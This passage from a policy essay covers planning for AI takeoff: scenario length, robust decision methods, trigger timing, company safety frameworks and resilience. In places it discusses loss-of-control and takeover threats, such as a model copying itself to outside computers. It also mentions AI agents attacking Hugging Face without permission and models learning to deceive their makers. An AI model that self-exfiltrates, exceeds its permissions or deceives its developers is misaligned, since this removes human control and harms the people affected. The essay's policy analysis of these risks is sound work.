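Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it. A state that gets most of its revenue from those companies depends less on its citizens, much as some governments funded by oil revenue do today. If people spend more time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment, handing over further decisions to AI may come to seem normal. Even a well-meant reform could contribute. One forecaster noted that if AI systems could vote, they would far outnumber people and hold nearly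 all the votes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence, and perhaps eventually the resources they need to live.

The main reply is that aligned AI would help people prevent a gradual loss of control, which would then happen only if they ignored good advice for years. They could ask their AI systems where events were heading and what to do about it. They would still own companies and elect governments, at least at first, so they could tax the profits of AI and reserve some decisions for people.

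This reply is persuasive if AI systems are aligned with people in general. But a system that faithfully serves a company's owners might advise them to replace their staff. Good advice also does not remove competitive pressure. Two rival countries might both understand that they would be better off keeping people in charge, but each might fear falling behind if it did so alone. AI could help them negotiate an agreement and check that both kept to it, so the disagreement is about whether people can coordinate while others still need them. They would have many chances if AI took several decades to replace most workers, but if it did so within two years, they might have to agree beforehand.

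A scenario that ends with "alignment is solved" is compatible with very different futures if it doesn't specify whom the AI systems obey, where ordinary people get their income and who could still remove a government. Answering these questions at the end might be enough, without writing another 50 years of the scenario.

### Reasoning back across several eras

The just-in-time researchers admit that AI at its limits is sometimes easier to think about than a particular moment on a realistic path there. They still advise thinking about the particular moment, and they plan only as far as a foresight horizon because they distrust conclusions reached by working back through several eras.

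A simple model shows how quickly such conclusions weaken. Suppose a planner wants to know which of two conditions today would lead to a better distant future. The planner works back one era at a time, asking which of two conditions at the start of each era would lead to the better one at its end. Let q be the chance of getting each answer right. A mistake in one era reverses the conclusion, and a mistake in another reverses it again, so the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. After k eras, the chance of this is

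½ × [1 + (2q − 1)^k].

| Number of eras | Right 70% of the time in each era | Right 90% of the time in each era |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 53% | 76% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |

A planner who is right 70 percent of the time in each era does barely better than a coin toss after three eras. If acting on a correct conclusion gains as much as acting on a wrong one loses, the planner's advice is worth only 6.4 percent as much as certain advice. The model also overstates the planner's odds, because it assumes only two options in each era, which lets two mistakes cancel out. With hundreds of options, they rarely would.

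Someone who cares about the very long term could answer that 6.4 percent of an enormous gain is still enormous. But if the planner's chance of being right were 47 percent instead of 53, the same action would do harm on average, and nobody can estimate their own accuracy about a post-superintelligence economy precisely enough to tell which it is.

A better answer is that some links in the chain are almost certain. Human extinction, for example, would rule out every later future that includes people. If q is 99 percent, the conclusion still has about a 95 percent chance of being right after five eras. Reasoning back from the end is therefore more reliable for identifying disasters to prevent than for choosing what to build. It supports preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship much more strongly than it supports a particular way to auction galaxies.

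Planners can also look for what several different ends have in common. The forecaster who worried about AI voters described four outcomes that might be stable: a treaty against building dangerously advanced AI, a superintelligent tool with no goals of its own, a single aligned superintelligence, and several that share an economy with people. All four need a way to ensure that nobody builds or modifies a dangerous system. A planner can infer this need without knowing which outcome will happen, but can't infer from it what inspectors would have to look for by then.

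The just-in-time researchers reason back from the end of the early period. They ask what position people should be in by then, and suggest that the distribution of power might matter a great deal. Viatopia addresses a similar question about a somewhat later date. Both approaches plan only as far as an intermediate point and leave the rest to people who will be closer to the end.

A short chain of reasoning is enough to justify verification equipment, but its later effects are less clear. An inspection system that prevents a dangerous training run in 2035 might help an authoritarian government watch its citizens in 2060. Governments could allow for this by giving the inspectors' powers an expiry date, so that people who knew more about conditions at the time would have to decide whether to renew them.

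## Can a plan be sound without knowing which future will come?

If governments gave inspectors' powers an expiry date, they would be planning to reconsider those powers later. Some planners design whole strategies this way. They ask how a proposed plan would do in many different futures and what would make it fail, without trying to settle which future is likely.

Governments more often agree on a forecast and then prepare for it. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, argues that this method fails when officials have many options, the situation is complex and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, which is when they most need help. Analysts may respond by adding detail, such as separating wheat from rye in a model of Ukrainian agriculture, but this may not improve the forecast. As the model grows, fewer people understand it,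 and its builders' early assumptions become harder to notice.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give a British example. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years.

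### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method RAND used in its terrorism insurance study, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. It has four steps:

1. The people involved in a decision list their goals, their options and the facts they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. Each run represents one possible future.
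3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. They look for changes that would fix these weaknesses and compare the benefits with the costs. They then either choose a plan or test a revised one.

The model only has to show roughly what would follow from each set of assumptions, not predict which future will come.

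In a small version of the treaty-verification problem, the equipment will take one, two or three years to build, and governments will need it in two, three, five or ten years, which gives 12 possible futures. If governments wait two years before they start building, the equipment is ready in time in 7 of the 12. The plan's weakness is that governments may need the equipment within three years, which is the case in all five failures. If they start building now, they are late only in the future where they need the equipment in two years and it takes three to build.

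A compromise would be to pay for design work now, which saves a year of building later, and still wait two years before deciding whether to build. This works in 9 of the 12 futures. The planners can then discuss whether success in two more futures justifies committing to build today.

These counts, like the number of published scenarios, are not probabilities. If the planners had also included futures in which governments need the equipment in 20 or 30 years, waiting would have worked in 13 of 18 futures instead of 7 of 12, although nothing about the world would have changed. Knowing when waiting fails is more useful, because it gives anyone who thinks governments might need the equipment within three years a reason not to wait.

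### A water plan for southern California

Lempert and colleagues describe how RDM changed a real plan. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing region of southern California, planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. It had not considered climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 simulated futures running to 2030.

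The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. The analysts had varied six uncertain quantities, but a combination of three explained most of the failures: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the share of rain reaching the underground reserves dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan would probably do reasonably well.

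RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, except that the agency would also compare projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap became too large. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive version, then recycled more water and stored more water from wet years in the plan, which reduced failures to 25. Making every improvement immediately would have removed nearly all of them, but would have been harder to carry out.

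So the regular checks accounted for 90 of the 95 reductions, and the extra early work for only five. These are model results reported by people who developed the method, and they do not show how the real water supply will turn out. The checks worked well because rainfall and demand, unlike conditions in a takeoff, change slowly compared with a five-year interval.

### Adaptive pathways

Dutch water planners use a related method, adaptive pathways, which focuses on when to change course. They first ask how long each action will keep working. A dike, for example, protects a town until the water reaches a certain height, whichever year that happens. They then map the other actions they could switch to before that point, and the routes between them.

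This is useful for takeoff because people who disagree about dates may still agree about conditions. They do not need to know whether AI will automate research in 2028 or 2038 to agree on what a government should do when it is close. A pathway for verifying limits on AI might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| First actions | Design the equipment and require new data centres to leave room for it |
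| Signpost | The length of task that AI can complete |
| Trigger | The length at which governments have agreed to act |
| Prepared switch | Order the equipment from manufacturers that have already agreed terms |
| Later switch | If a rival refuses inspections, restrict its access to chips |

The first actions should require few resources and leave later options open. If companies built data centres that nobody could inspect, for example, governments might no longer be able to verify a treaty. The planners also need to name who monitors the signpost that would trigger a change of plan and who has the authority to make that change.

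Organisations may still resist changing course. Popper describes how the US Department of Defense negotiates a set of official planning scenarios among its services. Once everyone has approved the set, nobody wants to reopen it, because new conditions might threaten one service's programmes. An adaptive plan could get stuck in the same way if a switch took money or power from the people who had to approve it.

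### Choosing the plan with the smallest regret

Planners can compare an adaptive plan with its alternatives by calculating each plan's regret, which is how much less it achieves in a given future than the best available plan would. They then choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) explains that the rule starts from the question "what happens if we are wrong?" Climate researchers use the rule when they cannot agree how likely each of their models is to be right.

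The table below uses invented payoffs for three plans. The regret is in brackets.

| Plan | Slow takeoff | Medium takeoff | Fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 4 (6) | 7 (0) | 9 (0) | 6 |
| Wait | 10 (0) | 5 (2) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Adapt on triggers | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |

Acting early wastes effort if takeoff is slow, and waiting is disastrous if it is fast. Adapting is not the best plan in either case, but it is never more than 4 points worse than the best, so it is the soundest choice when we don't know how fast takeoff will be.

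A more cautious rule, max-min, picks the plan with the best worst outcome. It also favours adapting here, because adapting's worst payoff is 5, compared with 4 for acting early and 0 for waiting. But *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that max-min is often too conservative. For example, it would prefer a plan with a payoff of 5.1 in every future to adapting, even though that plan gains only 0.1 in a fast takeoff and loses 2.9 in a slow one and 1.9 in a medium one. Minimax regret would still favour adapting, because the other plan's largest regret is 4.9.

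Adapting is the better choice only if the triggers work. If they fire too late in a fast takeoff and the payoff there drops from 5 to 2, adapting's largest regret rises to 7. Acting early is better once that payoff falls below 3. If the triggers are late in only some fast takeoffs, planners could use the average payoff, and adapting would still have the smaller regret as long as the triggers were late in less than two-thirds of them.

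The rule has two weaknesses that matter for takeoff. First, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which plan is best under the rule. Suppose a crash programme yields 12 in a fast takeoff and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 10, so it is not the best choice. But it increases the best possible result in a fast takeoff from 9 to 12, which raises adapting's largest regret to 7. Acting early still has a largest regret of 6, so it becomes the best choice.

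Second, extreme stakes can determine the result under this rule, just as they can under a probability threshold. If the payoffs in a fast takeoff were 100 times larger, because human survival depended on them, adapting would have a regret of 400 there. Acting early would then be the clear choice, however unlikely a fast takeoff was. Planners who wanted to avoid arguing about probabilities would have to argue instead about whether a fast takeoff was plausible enough to include.

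They may need to agree on very little, though. With the original payoffs, adapting does better on average than acting early whenever a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, whatever the chance of a medium one. Waiting does better than adapting only if the chance of a slow takeoff is greater than

50% + ¾ × the chance of a fast takeoff.

If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20 percent, for example, waiting is best only when the chance of a slow one is above 65 percent. Two people who accept that 20 percent but put the chance of a slow takeoff at 30 and 60 percent should both choose to adapt.

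### How early must a trigger fire?

A trigger has to leave enough time to prepare. If a capability doubles every d months and a preparation takes L months, the trigger must be no higher than

danger level / 2^(L/d).

With a doubling time of four months, one of the recent readings of METR's task horizon, the gap becomes large very quickly:

| Time needed to prepare | Doublings in that time | How far the trigger must be below the danger level |
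|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times |
| 3 years | 9 | 512 times |

These figures assume that people act on the day AI reaches the trigger. If they need six months to confirm the measurement and agree on a response, AI improves by a further factor of 2.8. The trigger for a two-year preparation would then have to be about 1/181 of the danger level.

Suppose governments would need working verification equipment by the time AI reached a horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year. If the equipment took one year to prepare, they would have to start when the horizon reached 250 hours. If it took two years, they would have to start at about 31 hours. Both horizons are above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure, so governments would need a better test to know when to start. If the equipment took three years, they would have to start at about four hours, which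 leading models have already passed, so it would be too late to wait for a sign.

The calculation is also sensitive to the doubling time. Suppose planners expect capability to double every four months and set a trigger at 1/64 of the danger level to get 24 months of warning. If capability doubles every 89 days instead, they get about 17.5 months.

A takeoff could shorten the warning further because the doublings would speed up. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 20 percent less time than the last, six doublings take less than 15 months. Even an unlimited number would take only 20 months. In reality something would eventually slow the process down, but two-year preparations begun today could still finish too late for any danger ahead.

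Setting a trigger very low leads to more false alarms, since progress might stall long before it becomes dangerous. Whether this matters depends on the cost of the response. The verification programme in the earlier example is worth funding at a probability of only 2 percent, so governments could tolerate up to 49 false alarms for every real one. A trigger that halted all AI development would need to produce far fewer false alarms for every real one.

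Planners can reduce this problem by giving each stage of a preparation its own trigger. If a two-year programme consists of a year of cheap design work followed by a year of expensive manufacturing, only the design work has to start when AI is 64 times below the danger level. Manufacturing can wait until AI is 8 times below it, when governments will know more about whether they need the equipment.

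Triggers also require signs that people can see. Drescher (2026) points out in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* that if companies or governments keep important information secret for as long as they can, a signpost may change only when it is already time to respond. Planners would then have to prepare for many futures, most of which would never happen.

### Trying these methods on AI

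Planners developed these methods mainly for subjects other than AI. Lempert's 2025 paper is about the Great Acceleration, 75 years of extraordinary growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. He argues that relying on predictions in such complex conditions can undermine trust in experts and lead to bad decisions. He recommends using several models and involving the people affected. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) contains conference proceedings on how hindsight and foresight could inform AI policy.

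In June 2026 Drescher proposed building a computer model that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures. Think tanks could use it to test their plans, find the situations in which those plans fail and prepare a response to each. Drescher compares ordinary scenario planning to working out a whole game of Othello from the opponent's most likely moves, which produces a plan that is useless after the first unexpected move. Exploratory modelling is more like testing a general strategy in billions of games, learning where it does badly and preparing for those positions.

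Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance at the time. It is difficult because nobody has a tested model of how governments and companies would behave in a takeoff, whereas Othello has fixed rules and the water agency could simulate rainfall, reserves and demand. Analysts could vary the numbers in a formula such as Cotra's, or the delay before a rival catches up, but they would still miss any event that the model's builders had not thought of. Drescher also notes that if many think tanks used versions of the same model, they might all make the same mistake. At present, their different plans provide some protection against this.

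Two months later, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that used the principles of RDM without a simulation. They chose four threats:

- a small group using AI to seize power
- people losing control of AI
- AI-assisted biological attacks
- AI-assisted cyberattacks

For each threat, they defined three features with two possible values each, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. They aimed for variety instead of likelihood, to avoid the bias in an American set of 15 national emergency scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

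The team then asked what a government would need to do in each scenario, such as contain a model that is already in use or organise a joint international response. For each ability, they judged whether it would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and how much harm it might do to others.

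In the large majority of cases, the raters thought the government could not act in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions were least able to respond to loss of control and seizures of power. They could handle more of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks.

The researchers also compared several rules for choosing what to prepare. One favoured anything that would help without causing much harm, and another counted only what a government would need in the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. If this result holds, a government could begin that work before deciding how much risk to accept. But under a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions helped in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model helped in 32 percent. A government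 that prepared only the most widely agreed actions could therefore be well coordinated but still unable to stop a dangerous system.

The researchers stress that these results are very tentative. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and made the judgments themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. The pilot tests what a government might need in a crisis, but not whether a whole strategy would succeed over several years.

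### Company safety frameworks as adaptive plans

AI companies' safety frameworks are the closest thing in use to an adaptive plan for takeoff. Anthropic's policy, for example, ties safeguards to what its models can do. Mengesha (2026) says in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal triggers and named decision-makers.

Two triggers may be only months apart, as OpenAI's recent experience shows. Its framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. If a company on that timeline had started a one-year security programme when it reached High, the programme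 would have finished about five months too late for Critical.

OpenAI acted before tests had confirmed a danger. Reuters reported in August that the company could not rule out the Critical level and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. This approach gives more warning than waiting for confirmation. The company began to release Astra in early September, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Reaching the trigger changed how OpenAI worked on the model and what it offered the public, but it did not prevent the release. Whether these measures were enough depends on how well the safeguards work.

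Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and changed what happens after a trigger. It dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. If a rival is just behind and keeps going, one company's pause may do little for safety, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is not much of a plan. But when two companies are close, neither has a significant lead, so if both follow this rule, neither will pause. That is when a race is likely to be most intense. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did in November, but governments and rivals can no longer rely on the old pledge.

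Mengesha criticises a related condition, which lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer has passed a danger level without similar safeguards. Publishing a condition like this is useful in a coordinated plan because other companies can take it into account in advance. This one only relaxes the rules, but companies could also publish conditions for becoming stricter together, for example by each agreeing to pause if the others do.

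The frameworks also sort dangers into separate categories and deal mainly with what happens inside one company. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. It is unclear what each company or agency would then have to do. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan for the same set of emergencies. The authority running it could check these plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

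Agreeing on where to put the triggers would still be hard. In experiments based on climate negotiations, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much was enough, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Companies are similarly unsure at what level AI becomes dangerous, and each can hope the next model will fall below that level. With a registry, each would at least know what the others intend to do.

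### Resilience, and whether there would be time for it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on predicting how AI will develop. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly even when its abilities improve quickly. They recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Examples include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and helping defenders use AI.

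They prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few approved companies. That restriction is hard to enforce, and if it fails once, a society that relied on it may have no other protection. It would also concentrate power, which could be a serious harm in itself if AI developed slowly. In terms of the regret table, they think drastic early action would lead to high regret in a slow takeoff, while resilience would help in most futures.

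Mengesha also thinks companies and governments neglect planning for when prevention fails, although he still considers prevention worth more investment. Even very reliable prevention can fail if enough people or systems test it. A 1 percent chance of failure at each attempt becomes about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over 100 independent attempts, just as the yearly risk of nuclear war accumulates over time.

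The main reply is that a fast takeoff would leave no time to adapt. People improved nuclear safety and disease control partly by learning from accidents and outbreaks over decades. Mengesha warns that this kind of learning may be impossible with AI, or too dangerous to attempt, because the harm could be more severe and people would have less time to respond. For example, if a government takes 18 months to pass a law after an incident, and AI capability doubles every four months, AI will be about 23 times as capable by the time the law passes.

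Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that most resilience measures do not have to wait for an incident. A government can improve its defences and reporting systems today. The central disagreement is over whether rapid progress inside AI companies would change the outside world equally fast, which they doubt. If AI can cause great harm only after people have put it in charge of important systems, slow adoption gives everyone time to respond. But some harm does not depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not need Hugging Face's permission to attack it.

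Resilience may also work better against some dangers than others. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, biological scenarios required few abilities that a government could not replace. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities the team rated were irreplaceable, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, it would have all of them only about 28 percent of the time. A government that relies on responding well to those scenarios needs almost everything in place before the crisis begins, and has a stronger reason to pay for prevention.

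## What does a scenario's length do to the decisions based on it?

Ministers are more likely to read one story, or an assistant's summary of it, than to look at thousands of simulated futures, and they will probably remember some parts better than others. A longer story gives them more to prepare for, but the added detail can make events seem more likely than they are.

### Why detail convinces people

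The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone, yet the second group gave the higher estimates. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found it with other questions too, including one they put to students:

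| Who answered | Outcome | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, outcome with a cause | Cause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | Russia invades Poland |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |
| Students | A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | An earthquake in California |

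The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version of the question, so the result cannot be explained by people taking "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion.

These errors are much more common when the events seem causally linked. In another experiment, 58 percent of students thought a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question instead involved two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55, 29 percent made the error. A scenario that explains how each event leads to the next will therefore tend to convince people more than a bare list of the same events, and long scenarios include such explanations throughout.

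Tversky and Kahneman chose their questions to produce errors, so the results do not show how common the fallacy is. The differences were also small in absolute terms, but small probabilities can matter in planning. The verification programme is worth funding if the chance that it will be needed is above 2 percent. If planners overestimated that chance by the same proportion as the forecasters did on Poland, a true chance of 0.7 percent would look like 2.4 percent, and they would fund the programme when they should not.

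One explanation is that people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine a path to it. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed this in *The Simulation Heuristic* and added an informal observation that how plausible a story seems depends much more on its weakest step than on its number of steps. If they are right, ten steps that are each 90 percent likely will seem more convincing than three that are each 70 percent likely, although both chains have about the same chance of happening in full. An author could then add several years to a scenario without making readers much more doubtful.

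Kahneman and Tversky also suspected that people overestimate the likelihood of changes that come from dramatic events and underestimate that of slow ones, though they offered this only as a hypothesis for others to test. The outcome in AI 2027 depends on one company's decision in October 2027. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe includes no comparable event, and readers may think it less likely for that reason alone.

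"The Simulation Heuristic", by Kahneman and Tversky, describes a small study of how people change a story. Students read about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged driver hit his car at a junction, and completed the sentence "If only...". When Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route. When he had taken his usual route, only 8 did. Nobody suggested that he could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. The students mostly replaced something unusual with something normal, and rarely added anything unusual. Likewise, people who are asked how an AI scenario might go differently could remove its strangest event but fail to think of surprises the author left out.

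### Why more stories can make estimates worse

Reading several scenarios may not keep people from believing too much in them. In a similar exercise, Tetlock had political experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and many possible futures for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible outcomes totaled 158 percent.

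The exercise made the experts less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that then did not happen. Accuracy fell most among open-minded specialists in the subject. Experts committed to one big theory dismissed the odder possibilities and so avoided the error.

Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent and reduce a 30 percent estimate to 19, but this would be right only if every estimate had risen in the same proportion. The most vivid possibilities probably rose most, so it is safer for experts to write down their probabilities before reading the scenarios, then justify any change and check that the total is still 100 percent.

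Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can still stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They also defend some precision in forecasts. A forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation may be more useful to people than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. But they warn against using a scenario as the main way to estimate a probability. An official who reads a story about a treaty that nobody can verify could reasonably add that problem to a list of things to consider, but should not judge how likely the problem is by how vivid the story is.

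### How readers understood the date in AI 2027

When the team began writing AI 2027, a long scenario, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, meaning he gave the event an even chance of having happened by then. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but changing the date would have meant a lot of work on an almost finished draft. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

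Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as a firm prediction. The most likely year can be unlikely, as these invented probabilities for the start of takeoff show:

| Year | Chance that takeoff starts then | Chance that it has started by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 | 8% | 61% |
| Later or never | 39% | – |

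Here 2027 is the most likely single year for takeoff to start, but its probability is only 18 percent, and the median is 2029.

One reader thought it slightly disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year when the authors' median forecasts were later. One author replied that any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles seemed fine to him if the team was open about it. The team was open about it, but people remembered the title. In November 2025 the authors explained in an added note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

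When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model a month later, news reports presented the model's later dates as a retreat. The group replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the articles had "substantial errors in their reporting". For example, it said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror implied that the default date on its forecasting website was Kokotajlo's view. The default used Lifland's estimates, as a note in the top left corner of the site explained. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

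A forecaster's date can also move later without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose 2027 ends without a takeoff, and the forecaster in the table has learned nothing else. The years from 2028 onwards had 72 percent of the original probability, so dividing each year's probability by 0.72 gives the new estimates. The chance of a takeoff starting in 2028 rises from 15 to 21 percent, but the chance of one by the end of 2030 is only 46 percent. The median has moved from 2029 to some time after 2030 because the most likely year has passed. A newspaper could report this as a retreat, although the forecaster's relative odds for the later years haven't changed.

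The Project's revisions in 2025 also reflected new evidence and modelling. One critic went through the original forecasting model in detail and found several mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix most of them and offered the critic $500, but still thought there was a serious possibility that AI would be able to outperform the best programmers by 2027. Such scrutiny takes technical skill and a lot of time, so most readers of the story had to judge the date without it.

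### Did the scenario change policy?

Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios. Few long reports on AI reach someone with the power to act on them. But the fact that he read it does not show what he concluded or whether it changed any of his decisions. He might have seen a case for slowing down, or another reason to stay ahead of China.

In July 2026 Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. AI 2027 had appeared 15 months earlier, but AI systems also improved a great deal in that time and many other people advised officials, so the order of events is weak evidence that the scenario had an effect. An official's statement that reading it changed a decision would be stronger evidence, as would a policy document that adopted one of its arguments. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to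 an audience that would probably not listen.

### Costs that the authors accept

In its article on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project admits that concrete stories have several drawbacks. People can get stuck on details, partly because a story doesn't show how sure its author is about each one. The group points out that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". The writer has to choose one outcome, and readers may then assume the writer is as sure of it as of everything else in the story.

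Readers also cannot easily tell which details the argument depends on. For example, AI 2027 predicted OpenAI's 2025 revenue almost correctly, but little in its story would change if that prediction had been wrong. It was less accurate about the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which affects how long that company could pause to check its AI. A reader who counted correct predictions would give both predictions the same weight.

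Writing a story can also mislead its authors by making them more confident even if they are still confused about parts they passed over quickly. The group thinks abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and it relies on outside reviewers to find what remains. Those reviewers need to look for missing explanations as well as false statements, because a sentence such as "the two countries agree to inspections" might leave the hardest part of a plan unexplained.

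The group thinks anchoring, or giving too much weight to one path, is perhaps the greatest of these risks. Its best guess about the future could still be unlikely, and writing that future out in detail makes it easier to imagine than the alternatives. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and writes several scenarios with different starting conditions and branches. But Tetlock's experiment suggests that the extra branches could create another problem if readers come to think all of them are likely.

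A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles, so the group recommends giving busy policymakers a short list of its main ideas. But a summary can lose the qualifications, since "superintelligence by the end of 2027" is much easier to remember than a range of dates with a different median for each author.

### Could a story help cause what it describes?

A longer scenario gives readers more opportunities to accept only the parts that suit them. This matters for scenarios about an AI race, which some people worry could encourage one. If American officials read that whichever country leads in 2027 will control the future, they may decide to go faster, and Chinese officials could reach the same conclusion from the same story. The race in AI 2027 ends badly, so anyone who believes the whole story has good reason not to race. But someone who believes the first half and doubts the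 ending might want to race harder.

Another version of this worry is that an AI model trained on detailed stories about AI deceiving its makers might learn to imitate the AI in those stories. Companies train models on huge amounts of text, which can include such stories. The AI Futures Project responded in 2025 with a post titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy".

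One more story would probably make little difference, because science fiction has described treacherous machines for decades and a company worried about a particular document could remove it from the training data. But companies may not bother to remove such stories, and realistic scenarios may influence models more than old novels do. Removing a story from the training data also wouldn't change its effect on human readers, though Plan A at least offers them a story in which the two governments cooperate.

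A scenario can also help prevent what it describes. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow down, its dates would be wrong because people heeded the warning. Checking the dates afterwards is therefore a poor way to judge whether publishing the scenario did any good, though it is a good test of the forecasting.

### Forgetting what comes after the last page

Officials usually use short scenarios for a different purpose. A department can test its policies against the five futures from the Government Office for Science without believing that any of them will happen. Having five also makes it harder to anchor on one, although the department still needs to avoid treating all five as likely.

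A short scenario can also lead people to act as if nothing important will happen after it ends, as the government did when it rejected the verification programme every year because it planned only two years ahead. A test against scenarios that end in 2030 would include all the development costs of a programme begun in December 2026, but only one year of use. If the equipment would be useful for ten years, the test would count only a tenth of the benefit.

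This mistake could affect many decisions about AI, because much of the change may come after 2030. Ord's forecast gives a roughly 80 percent chance that transformative AI arrives after the British scenarios end, or never. A department that prepared only for those scenarios would ignore most of the dates he considers possible. The office's brief outlook to 2040 should help, provided that people use it when they test policies.

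Readers of a long scenario can make the same mistake when its date passes. If there is no takeoff in 2027, some will conclude that the danger was imaginary. But in the invented forecast above, 72 percent of the probability fell after 2027, so officials who cancelled their preparations in January 2028 would be wrong to assume the risk had passed.

### Better ways to report a scenario

Authors can prevent some of these errors by stating how sure they are about each period. They should give separate probabilities for the story as a whole and for the steps their advice depends on.

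A scenario about treaty verification could begin with a table like this one, in which the numbers are invented:

| Period | Futures out of 100 in which the story so far is roughly right | Step on which the advice depends | Futures out of 100 in which that step happens | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60 | Training still needs large data centres | 95 | Whether new data centres must leave room for inspection equipment |
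| 2028–2029 | 25 | Rival governments want limits on AI | 40 | Whether to order the equipment |
| 2030–2032 | 5 | Inspectors can still find most of the chips | 50 | How long the inspectors' powers should last |

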